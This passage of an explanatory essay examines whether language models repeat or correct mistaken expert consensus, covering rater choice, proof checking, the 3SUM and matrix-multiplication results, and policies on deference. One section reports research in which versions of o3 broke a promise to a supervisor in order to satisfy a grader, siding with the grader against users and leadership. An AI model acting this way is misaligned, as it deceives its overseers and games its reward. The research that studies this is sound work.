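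Hall's team also told the models to be neutral. The new answers acknowledged uncertainty and gave arguments from both sides, and readers trusted them more. This supports a good objection to the arithmetic about A and B, that raters can prefer a third answer. Suppose C says that most economists accept A but the evidence is disputed, and 60% of raters prefer C to A. If the model was equally likely to give A or C before training, and β is 0.1, the trained model will give C about 58 times as often as A. The amplification that suppresses minority views can therefore also make a model mention them reliably.

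A calibrated model is less confident only where it is more likely to be wrong, so hedging often is not enough. In the economists' poll, the models almost never chose "strongly agree", which looks more like caution applied to everything. Tang and colleagues found that models weakened their position in 44.3% of the turns in which the simulated user appealed to emotion. A user being upset is not evidence about traffic lights, so a calibrated model would have kept the same confidence.

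Some models hedge when it is sensible to, such as on propositions that divided the economists or on retracted claims about Covid-19. But people had already disagreed publicly about these subjects.

Raters would probably reinforce a field's mistaken consensus. They can reward a hedged answer as fair when they know that a question is disputed. But when everyone in the profession accepts one view, a hedged answer looks evasive or seems to give credit to cranks, so raters choose the answer that states the accepted view. Training then teaches the model not to hedge on a question the profession may have wrong.

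### Learning what the grader wants

Developers also use reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks. A model can earn a high score by doing what its developers intended or by working out what the grader rewards, and the two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart.

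Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewarded honesty and a leadership that wanted the task finished at any cost. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by using a certain file-editing tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

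A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test with harmless choices of coding style gave similar results. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

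Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that this was a single training run and that most of the tasks were short programming tasks. They didn't test medical or economic beliefs. But if the tendency carries over to fields where the grader's answer key comes from a textbook or a panel of experts, a model that aims for the grader's approval would give the accepted answer even when its own reasoning pointed to a flaw in it.

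### Lay, expert and AI raters

Lay raters can recognise an answer that is unclear, rude or contrary to everyday experience, and they know the most notorious myths are false. On a technical question, they may have little except tone to judge by. Experts can catch popular misconceptions, outdated advice and dangerous omissions, but they may miss errors in the doctrines they learned as part of their training.

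The formula shows how much the choice of raters can matter. Suppose 70% of lay raters but only 5% of experts believe a popular myth. If the model starts with even odds of repeating the myth and β is 0.5, training on the lay raters' choices would put it in 84% of answers, and training on the experts' choices would put it in 0.3%. Now suppose 95% of experts believe an error, while lay raters know nothing about it and split evenly. Training on lay ratings would leave the error in 50% of answers, and training on expert ratings would raise that to 99.7%.

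AI raters are cheap enough to grade millions of answers. They can check arithmetic and consistency without fatigue, and can look for retraction notices if they have a search tool. Shapira and colleagues consider written rules and AI oversight a promising way to avoid inheriting human raters' biases. These methods could well reduce flattery, but an AI rater was trained on the same medical literature as the model it grades, and people who accept a doctrine will write rules that agree with it.

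Instructions can also introduce new faults. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. They trained a small Llama model with judges that emphasised these values and with judges that played them down. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the judges emphasised the values. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it, so the danger comes more from particular instructions than from using AI judges at all.

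Shapira and colleagues suggest that the person who writes a prompt should not also rate the answers, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. A separate rater could catch a misconception that only the prompt writer holds. But if both learned the same mistaken doctrine, the second rater will prefer the same wrong answer.

When some raters know the correct answer, their votes remain in the rating data even after training has almost removed that answer from the model. A developer could search the data for questions on which, say, most of the statisticians disagreed with the majority, but this would not reveal errors that every rater shares.

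## Mathematics, where a proof can overrule expert expectation

A mathematical proof can reveal a mistake that every expert shares, because it settles a question regardless of what they expected. In October and November 2026, AI-generated proofs overturned several beliefs that theoretical computer scientists had held for decades.

### What a proof checker checks

A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. The best-known one is Lean, which is also a language for writing theorems precisely enough for a computer to read. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. By definition, the numbers are 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is also even. Lean accepts the proof because each step applies a definition or an established rule. Lean would reject any proof that the sum of two odd numbers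 is odd, even if every textbook contained the claim.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its author says. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes Comparator, a tool that checks that a proof establishes exactly a given statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A sceptic can then check the statement and its definitions without reading the proof.

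Proofs can arrive faster than people can read them. OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October 2026, some with Lean certificates. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. The same month, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of which had been formalised in Lean, because of a sign error.

### Multiplying matrices

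A matrix is a grid of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second, so multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices the usual way takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use only seven by multiplying sums of entries, such as (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), and reusing the results.

A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so the same trick works twice and needs 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Every further doubling of the size multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. For n-by-n matrices, the work therefore grows as about n^2.81 instead of n³.

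The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as a power of n. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power that any method can reach or approach. It can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries and a method must produce them all.

| Exponent | Growth in work when n doubles | n^ω for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (usual method) | 8 times | 1,000,000 |
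| 2.81 (Strassen, 1969) | 7 times | about 412,000 |
| 2.371 (best known in 2024) | 5.2 times | about 55,000 |
| 2.25 (the true value) | 4.8 times | about 32,000 |
| 2 (what most experts expected) | 4 times | 10,000 |

The last column leaves out constant factors, so it indicates growth and isn't a real count of steps.

According to IFLScience, most experts thought that multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices would eventually take 10,000 steps, or 100 to the power of 2. The reasons for expecting an exponent of 2 were weak. Opinions came down to "a sense of how the world should be", according to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021). In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence" in 2. He doubted them only because he saw no strong argument either way.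 The record exponent had kept falling, which was suggestive, but no published result ruled out any value between 2 and 2.371.

Feedback in mathematics is decisive only once somebody has a proof. Until then, a belief about an open problem can last as long as a mistaken belief in medicine. This question had been open since the late 1960s, and a language model trained on the literature would have learned that ω was probably 2.

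In early October, OpenAI released a proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is at most 9/4 over the complex numbers. Rafael Pass soon found an independent proof, and other researchers extended the result to every number system of the relevant kind. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) reworked OpenAI's proof for human readers. These results still allowed ω to be 2.

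On 24 November OpenAI released the other half, a 111-page AI-generated proof that no method can do better than 9/4. As Maier explains, the proof starts from the assumption that some method beats 9/4 by a fixed margin. Such a method could be used to repeatedly compress a certain kind of network that tests whether the items in a list are all different. But a separate argument shows that these networks can be compressed only so far, and enough rounds would pass that limit, so the method can't exist.

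The paper also gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n-by-n matrices. For 100-by-100 matrices that is 15,812, so 10,000 steps could not be enough. Lean has checked the exponent but not this exact minimum. The formal version leaves out division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing it doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. Outsiders have rerun part of the check. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that two separate checkers accepted the Lean proof about list-testing networks.

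### Two assumptions beneath many other results

The expectation that ω was 2 was mostly a hope about future algorithms. A large body of research relied on two other mistaken beliefs.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 1, 2, 5, 9, the numbers −7, 2 and 5 do. The standard method takes time proportional to n² for a list of n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two places on a map, and the standard method takes time proportional to n³ for n places. Researchers had managed only slight improvements, so they adopted the hypotheses that no algorithm could lower either exponent by any fixed amount.

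Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm that Claude discovered. The exponents fall to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP, which is enough because the hypotheses ruled out any fixed improvement, however small. For a list of a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 saves only about 1.6% of the steps, and the algorithm's enormous constant factors would outweigh that saving.

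Other results depended on these hypotheses through reductions, which turn a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another. For example, researchers had shown that a substantially faster way to compare two branching structures, such as folded RNA molecules, would give a faster algorithm for APSP. Since they believed that no such APSP algorithm existed, they concluded that the comparison must be slow too, which gave them a reason to stop looking for a faster method.

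Many papers drew conclusions of this kind, and those that depended on the same hypothesis would all fail if it was false. Kahneman and Klein's warning about redundant and flimsy evidence applies here, even though each reduction was a valid proof.

The reductions are still valid, and some now work as algorithms. Comparing branching structures became faster as soon as APSP did, because reductions connect the two problems in both directions. For other problems, such as finding three points on a line, the known reduction works in only one direction. No one has found faster algorithms for those problems yet, but the evidence that they are hard is gone.

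Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) records what one expert, Bill Gasarch, believed beforehand. In November 2026 he published, unchanged, a note he had written about two years earlier that described both hypotheses as widely believed. His reasons were his own opinion and the failure of many people to find faster algorithms, which he said was not mathematical evidence.

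Gasarch wrote the same about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted this hypothesis too, as did Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose result Lean has checked. A fourth assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true, so he scored himself one out of four.

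That score probably makes experts' beliefs look worse than they are. A single fast algorithm refutes the claim that none exists, while proving the claim requires showing that every possible algorithm is slow. False assumptions of this type therefore tend to be settled sooner than true ones.

### How Claude reached an answer the field had rejected

An Anthropic employee had asked an internal Claude model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found an algorithm that undermined them, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input.

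The main ingredients of the new algorithm had been in print since the early 1980s. Don Coppersmith had published a fast method for multiplying long, thin matrices, based on an identity discovered by Arnold Schönhage. The new algorithm follows Coppersmith's method but skips calculations that affect only unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Combining these earlier results resembles what Abreu and colleagues call skill generalization, where a model combines facts from different experts, except that here researchers had also repeatedly published the opposite conclusion.

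Vassilevska Williams later tried two publicly available Claude models on a related set of conjectures. When she gave them a student's 2023 notes on the approach along with Coppersmith's paper, each model refuted the conjectures in under half an hour. Without the notes, all six attempts failed, and in one the model concluded that the approach probably wouldn't work. She then guided the models that had the notes to the refutation of the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, but they doubted it because the result seemed too extraordinary. She ran the version with the notes only once per model, but the results suggest that a model can produce a correct argument against a consensus and still favor the consensus.

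### Keeping the attempts that pass

Imitation favours whatever answer is common in the training text, while a proof checker can pick out a correct answer that is rare. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of proving a theorem in one attempt. Its most common output will be a failure, so the kind of vote that helped the chess models would not help here. But if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

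1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99.3%

The checker discards the rest automatically.

Developers can then train the model on the attempts that passed. If an accepted proof gets a reward of 1, a rejected one gets 0 and β is 0.1, the formula for preference fine-tuning raises the odds of an acceptable proof about 22,000-fold. A success rate of 0.5% would become about 99%. The same amplification that can override a minority of well-informed raters now favours the correct answer, however few people believe it. This calculation applies to a theorem used in training, but success on new theorems depends on how well the model generalises. If every attempt fails, the model gets no training signal.

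*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested the search part of this recipe on 492 open conjectures about number sequences, all written in Lean. Language models with a few simple tools resolved 147 of them on a budget of $50 per attempt. Access to 476,000 research papers didn't improve their results on a smaller set, so the models weren't succeeding by looking up answers. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention, so few would have had an expert consensus to overturn.

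The 3SUM discovery fits the recipe less well. It came from one long session, and Anthropic certified the main results in Lean only after Alman and Vassilevska Williams had finished their paper, so the proof checker may have played no part in the discovery.

### Rerunning an economist's analysis

Economics has no equivalent of Lean, but AI agents can repeat an analysis many times. Serafin Grundl gave AI agents and human economists the same tasks of estimating cause and effect from data. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), the median estimates of the AI agents and the humans were generally similar. Estimates varied substantially between runs of the same AI system, but the humans produced more extreme estimates.

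AI reviewers ranked the analyses by two versions of OpenAI's Codex in the top two places, Claude Code's third and the humans' last, whichever model did the reviewing. This is weak evidence that the AI analyses were better, because the reviewers may prefer work that resembles their own.

Rerunning an analysis can expose a coding error, a result that depends on one arbitrary choice, or a published number that doesn't follow from the data. It can't expose a mistaken method that everyone uses. Suppose a higher minimum wage reduces employment by 1%, but states tend to raise it when employment is already growing 2 percentage points faster than elsewhere. An analyst who just compares states that raised the wage with states that didn't will get

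−1 + 2 = +1%

If 100 analysts make this comparison and their errors have a standard deviation of one point, their average will have a standard error of 0.1 points. They will agree closely on an effect with the wrong sign, and adding 10,000 AI agents will make them agree even more closely.

AI agents learned their methods largely from economists' writing, so similar median estimates could mean that both groups were right or that both made the same mistake. The agents' fewer extreme estimates could mean that they made fewer blunders or that their methods varied less. Researchers could partly tell these explanations apart by planting a known effect in artificial data or by using questions that a randomised experiment has already answered.

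Lean could verify a theorem that a method gives the right answer if employment in the two groups of states would otherwise have grown equally fast. But a proof can't establish whether employment would have grown equally fast, because that depends on facts about the states.

### Judgment without a checker

Training on proofs and programs might still improve a model's judgment in fields like economics. A model that has learned to look for gaps in proofs might also notice that a medical argument depends on an unsupported assumption. But many of a field's shared errors come from its data or starting assumptions, and careful reasoning from those leads to the same mistakes.

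The evidence from 2026 is indirect and mostly discouraging. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of solving open problems in geometric analysis. It gave chances between 50% and 99% for the 92 problems that were still open, but produced answers to only 11. The study may not have allowed estimates below 50%, which would exaggerate the overconfidence. Even so, the overconfidence appeared in mathematics, where training with a checker should help most.

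Højmark and colleagues found that o3 has a habit of siding with the grader. In mathematics, this habit does little harm as long as the checker accepts only valid proofs of the intended statement. It would do more harm if it carried over to fields where experts write the answer key.

A more direct test would compare versions of one model from before and after training on mathematics and programming. Researchers could ask both versions about medical or psychological claims that most experts accepted at the model's knowledge cutoff. The claims would include some that later studies refuted and some that held up. If the later version doubted more of the refuted claims without doubting more of the sound ones, that would be good evidence that the training had improved its judgment.

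## Whether a model should repeat expert consensus

Later evidence can show that a model repeated a mistake, but nobody has that evidence when a user asks the question. The developer still has to decide what the model should do when most experts believe one thing and an argument supports a different conclusion. Philosophers have long debated what people should do in the same situation.

### Why most people should defer

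In *Do your own research!* (2022), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that laypeople who investigate a technical subject themselves are more likely to end up with false beliefs than those who accept the expert consensus. Someone who looks into why the Twin Towers collapsed will find plausible claims about the melting point of steel and has no good way to tell which are misleading. Diligence doesn't solve this problem, and Levy cites research on online groups that rejected official advice on masks during the Covid-19 pandemic even though some of them ran tutorials on collecting and analysing infection data.

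In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), Michael Huemer compared three responses to a disputed public question: adopting the experts' view, weighing the arguments yourself and suspending judgment. He argued that weighing the arguments is usually the worst of the three, because a layperson who disagrees with the experts is more likely to be wrong than they are. When the experts are divided, suspending judgment may be best.

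Even when a field is wrong, a particular dissenter is usually wrong too. Suppose a field has a 60% chance of being right on some question, and ten rival theories contradict both the field and one another. At most one of the ten can be true, so their chances add up to at most 40%, an average of at most 4% each. A chatbot that endorsed one of them would repeat it to everyone who asked, possibly millions of people.

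Levy originally wrote that deferring to a consensus was a reliable way to gain knowledge. After a reviewer brought up the replication crisis, he weakened the claim to say that deferring was much more reliable than doing your own research. He thinks people who rely on themselves tend to do no better than people who rely on an unreliable authority.

Levy's warning may not apply to a language model, because it is meant for laypeople, and he says that experts can and must do their own research. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, defines experts as people who are significantly more reliable than others in some domain because they have far greater capacities or far more evidence. That definition doesn't require a degree, so a model might qualify in a field where someone has measured its reliability. Claude's refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis is a good reason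 to take its arguments about algorithms seriously. But Levy also stresses that expertise is narrow. An expert in cognitive neuroscience may be unable to judge a claim about how the brain develops, so a model's record in mathematics is weak evidence about its judgment in nutrition.

### Successful theories that turned out false

The best-known historical argument against trusting a consensus comes from the philosopher Larry Laudan. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), he listed about a dozen once-successful theories that scientists later rejected, including the humoral theory of medicine, the caloric theory of heat and the ether. He guessed that for every successful theory we still accept, one could find half a dozen that failed. If scientists were wrong about such successful theories in the past, they may also be wrong about the ones they accept today.

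Peter Vickers's *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) probably offers the best reply. Vickers thinks a claim is safe when at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it as fact without hedging, and they form a large, international and diverse community. Most of the theories Laudan cites come from periods when no such community existed. Vickers is more cautious about fundamental physics, where quite different theories can fit the same observations.

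This standard excludes much of what people loosely call consensus. Computer scientists called the claim about 3SUM a hypothesis, and few economists would state the effect of a minimum wage as a plain fact. Vickers's argument is therefore compatible with many of the errors that models inherit. It gives much stronger support to the claims that the Earth is round and that smoking is linked to cancer than to a recent treatment guideline. Its weak point is diversity, because scientists in forty countries who learned from the same textbooks and rely on the same few studies may be no more independent than Condorcet's voters who share a doctrine.

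Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) explains how a field can stay wrong even when its members are clever. Decision-makers may gain nothing from being right, they may be unable to tell which adviser knows the answer, or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that no one can escape by acting alone. For example, a researcher who submits work to journals that reward novelty would hurt her career by spending years on replications, even if she thinks the field needs them.

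One of his examples is his wife's severe winter depression, which the standard treatment, a light box, hadn't helped. He wondered whether she needed far more light, couldn't find a study that had tried it, and hung more than a hundred LED bulbs in their home. Her symptoms improved. A single patient with no comparison can't establish that the treatment works. But he was arguing that nobody had much incentive to run the obvious experiment, and the relevant evidence for that claim is the missing study.

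A defender of deference can answer that bad incentives make a field less trustworthy, but they don't make its critics more trustworthy. Sellers of miracle cures also have explanations for why doctors won't test their products. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He recommends deferring where people have strong incentives to get the answer right, as with the price of a heavily traded share, and prefers cheap tests to confident theorising. The bulbs cost a few hundred dollars and were unlikely to do serious harm.

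In a reply to two critics, Simpson and Handfield, Levy says that novices "should not unthinkingly trust apparent experts", and he mentions what he calls the "recent hostile takeover" of the US health department. An official body can change its position because its leadership changed, even if there is no new evidence and the specialists haven't changed their minds. When that happens, a model that is supposed to follow the experts has to decide who they are.

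### How reliable the field has to be

Much of this disagreement comes down to two quantities: how often the field's settled claims are true, and how good the evidence against this one is. Suppose a field has 1,000 settled claims, of which 900 are true and 100 are false. A certain kind of objection applies to 10% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones, so it counts five to one against any claim it applies to. Bayes' theorem gives

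odds after the objection = odds before × (chance of the objection if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

The odds that a claim is true start at 9 to 1. Multiplying them by one-fifth gives 1.8 to 1, so the claim is still 64% likely to be true. Counting gives the same answer, because the objection applies to 90 true claims and 50 false ones, and 90 out of 140 is 64%. If only 60% of the field's settled claims are true, the odds start at 1.5 to 1 and fall to 0.3 to 1, so the claim is only 23% likely to be true.

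The table compares a model that always repeats the consensus with one that sides with the objection whenever there is one.

| Settled claims that are true | Chance a claim is true after the objection | Wrong answers per 1,000, always repeating the consensus | Wrong answers per 1,000, siding with the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 10 | 104 |
| 90% | 64% | 100 | 140 |
| 83.3% | 50% | 167 | 167 |
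| 60% | 23% | 400 | 260 |

With evidence this strong, a model that follows good arguments against the consensus makes as many mistakes as one that ignores them when five-sixths of the field's settled claims are true. It makes more mistakes when a larger share are true, and ten times as many in a field that is right 99% of the time. In the field that is right 60% of the time, it makes about a third fewer. That contradicts Levy's view that self-reliance does no better than an unreliable authority, but only if the model's evidence really is worth five to one.

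That proviso is hard to meet. In Thelwall's test, Gemma reported methodological errors in at least 97% of the papers. If it objected to true claims at that rate and to every false claim, an objection would be at most 1.03 times as likely for a false claim as for a true one, and the probability that a claim in the 90% field is true would fall only to 89.7%. A clever model can write a persuasive objection to almost anything, so persuasiveness is a poor measure of how much an objection should count.

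The evidence also has to be independent of the consensus. Suppose a model finds an objection in a paper from 1990. If the specialists read that paper, ran the obvious check and kept their view, the consensus already reflects the objection, and it would be a mistake to count it again at full strength. Agreement with the consensus can also be double-counted. Someone who is 60% confident in a field's view and treats a chatbot's agreement as five-to-one support will become 88% confident. If the chatbot learned its opinion from the field's own textbooks, the right figure is still 60%. A proof, a fresh analysis of raw data or an unpublished replication is much closer to independent evidence.

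Nobody has good figures for how often each field's settled claims are true. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. About 40% contradicted the practice and 38% supported it. Researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt, so the 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole. Psychology's replication rate of about one-half applies to single papers, not to claims the whole field had settled on. A model can probably assume that chemistry's settled claims are true often enough to repeat. It's hard to say whether the same is true of advice on diet or claims about the long-run effects of a policy.

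### What developers and governments ask for

Anthropic gives Claude the most explicit permission to disagree. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how Claude should think and behave, Anthropic asks Claude to hold calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is in tension with "official scientific or government bodies". It also asks Claude to say so plainly when the evidence is clear. A calibrated model would still usually agree with those bodies, for the reasons in the table.

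OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, told models in its October 2025 version to answer factual questions by "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support" (OpenAI, 2025). Where a topic has several perspectives, models were to give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and support normally agree, but they don't when the consensus is mistaken. If 95% of a field accepts a claim because of one weak experiment, the claim has a lot of acceptance and little support, and the rule doesn't specify how to combine the two.

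The same version also has a rule against sycophancy, under which the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrased the question. GPT-4o broke that rule when it rejected myths about the brain if asked about them directly, but then wrote lesson plans based on them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. The article also explains that only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity, so a user who wants the case for a minority view has to ask for it.

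The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, while another value, care, includes following relevant professional norms. These two could conflict in medicine, where the professional norm is usually to follow the guideline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases.

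The US government's rules cover only the models that it buys. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) requires those models to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and to acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". It doesn't mention expert consensus or define reliable information. It also requires neutrality and forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, unless a user prompts for them or can readily see them. Developers can meet the disclosure requirement by publishing documents such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

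Someone has to decide which beliefs count as scientific and which as ideological, and the order already does this in some cases. It lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that distort AI output, although many social scientists study both. Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts,’* (2025) reports that the administration's AI action plan also recommended removing references to climate change and misinformation from a voluntary federal framework for managing AI risks. Editing the framework doesn't change what a model says about the climate, but a company that wants federal contracts might reasonably wonder which scientific claims the government will regard as neutral.

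A model that faithfully followed any of these rules should give the same answer on whether vaccines cause autism. The rules differ where specialists agree but the evidence is thin. In that case, Anthropic's wording favours the evidence, OpenAI's 2025 wording gives some weight to both the evidence and the consensus, and the order leaves the judgement to a federal agency.

### When the experts consult the model

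A model's answers can affect what a field believes next, because researchers, students and reviewers now use the same models. The discussion so far has left this out by treating the field's opinion as fixed, whether or not the model follows it.

Suppose someone has written a correct paper that refutes a doctrine, and each journal has a 70% chance of rejecting it. If the journals decide independently, the chance that five in a row reject it is

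0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

Suppose an author submits a paper to five journals, each with about a 70% chance of rejecting it. If the reviewers judge it independently, at least one journal will probably accept it. If they all put the paper into the same chatbot and follow its verdict, the first rejection almost guarantees the other four. The chance that all five reject it is then about 70%, even though the average reviewer is no worse than before, because the author no longer benefits from asking different people.

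Training on model-written text could add to this. In the earlier example, 950 documents state a doctrine and 50 correct it. A model at a low temperature repeats the doctrine nearly every time. If people use it to write another 1,000 documents, the correction's share falls from 5% to about 2.5%, and another 2,000 would reduce it to about 1.25%. The real decline should be slower, because developers can filter out some of this text and people will keep writing new corrections.

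Researchers have measured parts of this process. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of peer reviews at several AI conferences. The models available to reviewers tend to agree with one another, as the economists' poll showed. Practitioners also follow models' recommendations. In the Google study of primary care, physicians' plans matched the guidance much more often after the physicians saw an AI's advice. That was an improvement if the guidance was right, but the same deference would spread any error in it.

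The largest study of AI's effect on research is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but AI-assisted research covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics and was associated with 22% less engagement between scientists. Most of those papers used older kinds of machine learning, which work best where data are plentiful, so the narrowing may have little to do with chatbots. The study also measured topics rather than beliefs, and a field that studies fewer topics could still be right about all of them.

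None of these studies measured how long a false belief survives, which matters most here. There is also evidence that models can correct mistaken beliefs, since one refuted the 3SUM hypothesis. It's plausible that models will help correct errors sooner where a proof or a dataset can settle the matter and make them last longer elsewhere, but nobody has shown either.

### What an answer could contain

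The simplest policy is to state only the consensus. This is short, suits a patient who needs to know whether to take a tablet, and makes the fewest mistakes in a reliable field. But it makes a claim with a century of evidence behind it sound the same as one nobody has ever tested. A model that gives only its own judgment would do better in some unreliable fields, but users couldn't tell when its opinion was eccentric. Presenting both sides equally avoids taking a position, but it makes a claim that is 99% likely to be true look like an open question.

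A better policy for contested or poorly tested subjects is to separate these things. Suppose someone had asked in 2005 whether a healthy 60-year-old man should have a PSA test. A good answer might have gone roughly like this:

- Many American doctors recommend the test, and have done since the 1990s.
- No large randomised trial has yet reported whether it reduces deaths. Two are under way.
- The main objection is that earlier diagnosis makes survival look longer even if nobody lives longer, and that treatment can cause incontinence and impotence.
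- The model's own estimate is that the test is somewhat less useful than most doctors think, with low confidence.

Someone reading this could still follow the doctors, but he would also know that their advice had not passed the test most likely to overturn it, which he couldn't have learned from the first line alone.

The age of a consensus is informative only alongside the history of attempts to refute it. An old belief deserves more trust than a new one if it has survived fifty years of serious testing, but it may simply have gone untested. The date of the last good test would therefore be more useful than the date the belief arose. Models are poor at dating beliefs from memory, as the tests on revised guidelines showed, so they need to search for these dates. The strength of a consensus is also hard to state, because few fields poll their members as the Chicago centre polls economists.

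The model's own estimate is the riskiest line. It may just restate the first line, and a reader who counts it as a second opinion will then become overconfident. It may also change as the user argues. The models in SPINE often gave in to a simulated user who kept arguing, so an estimate given at the end of a long argument is much less reliable than one given at the start. A developer could get the estimate from a separate copy of the model that hasn't seen the user's opinion.

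Levy recommends that curious laypeople explore the evidence to understand it, while expecting not to overturn the experts' view. The same advice would suit students using a chatbot. A student could ask for the strongest case against a doctrine and learn a good deal about why specialists believe it, without the model changing its answer about whether the doctrine is true. A researcher, however, can check an objection herself, so a model that left out every idea with a 10% chance of being right would omit the ideas most useful to her.

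Developers could find out whether a model's disagreements with expert consensus deserve any weight by keeping a record of them. Before the results of a large trial or replication came out, the developer would publish a dated record of the model's summary of the field's view, its own probability and its reason for any difference. The developer could later use Brier scores to check whether the model had predicted better than the consensus on the questions where they disagreed. The psychology replication challenges already work somewhat like this. In slow fields the results might take ten years, and the model would be obsolete by then, but developers of later models would still learn how far to trust that training method.
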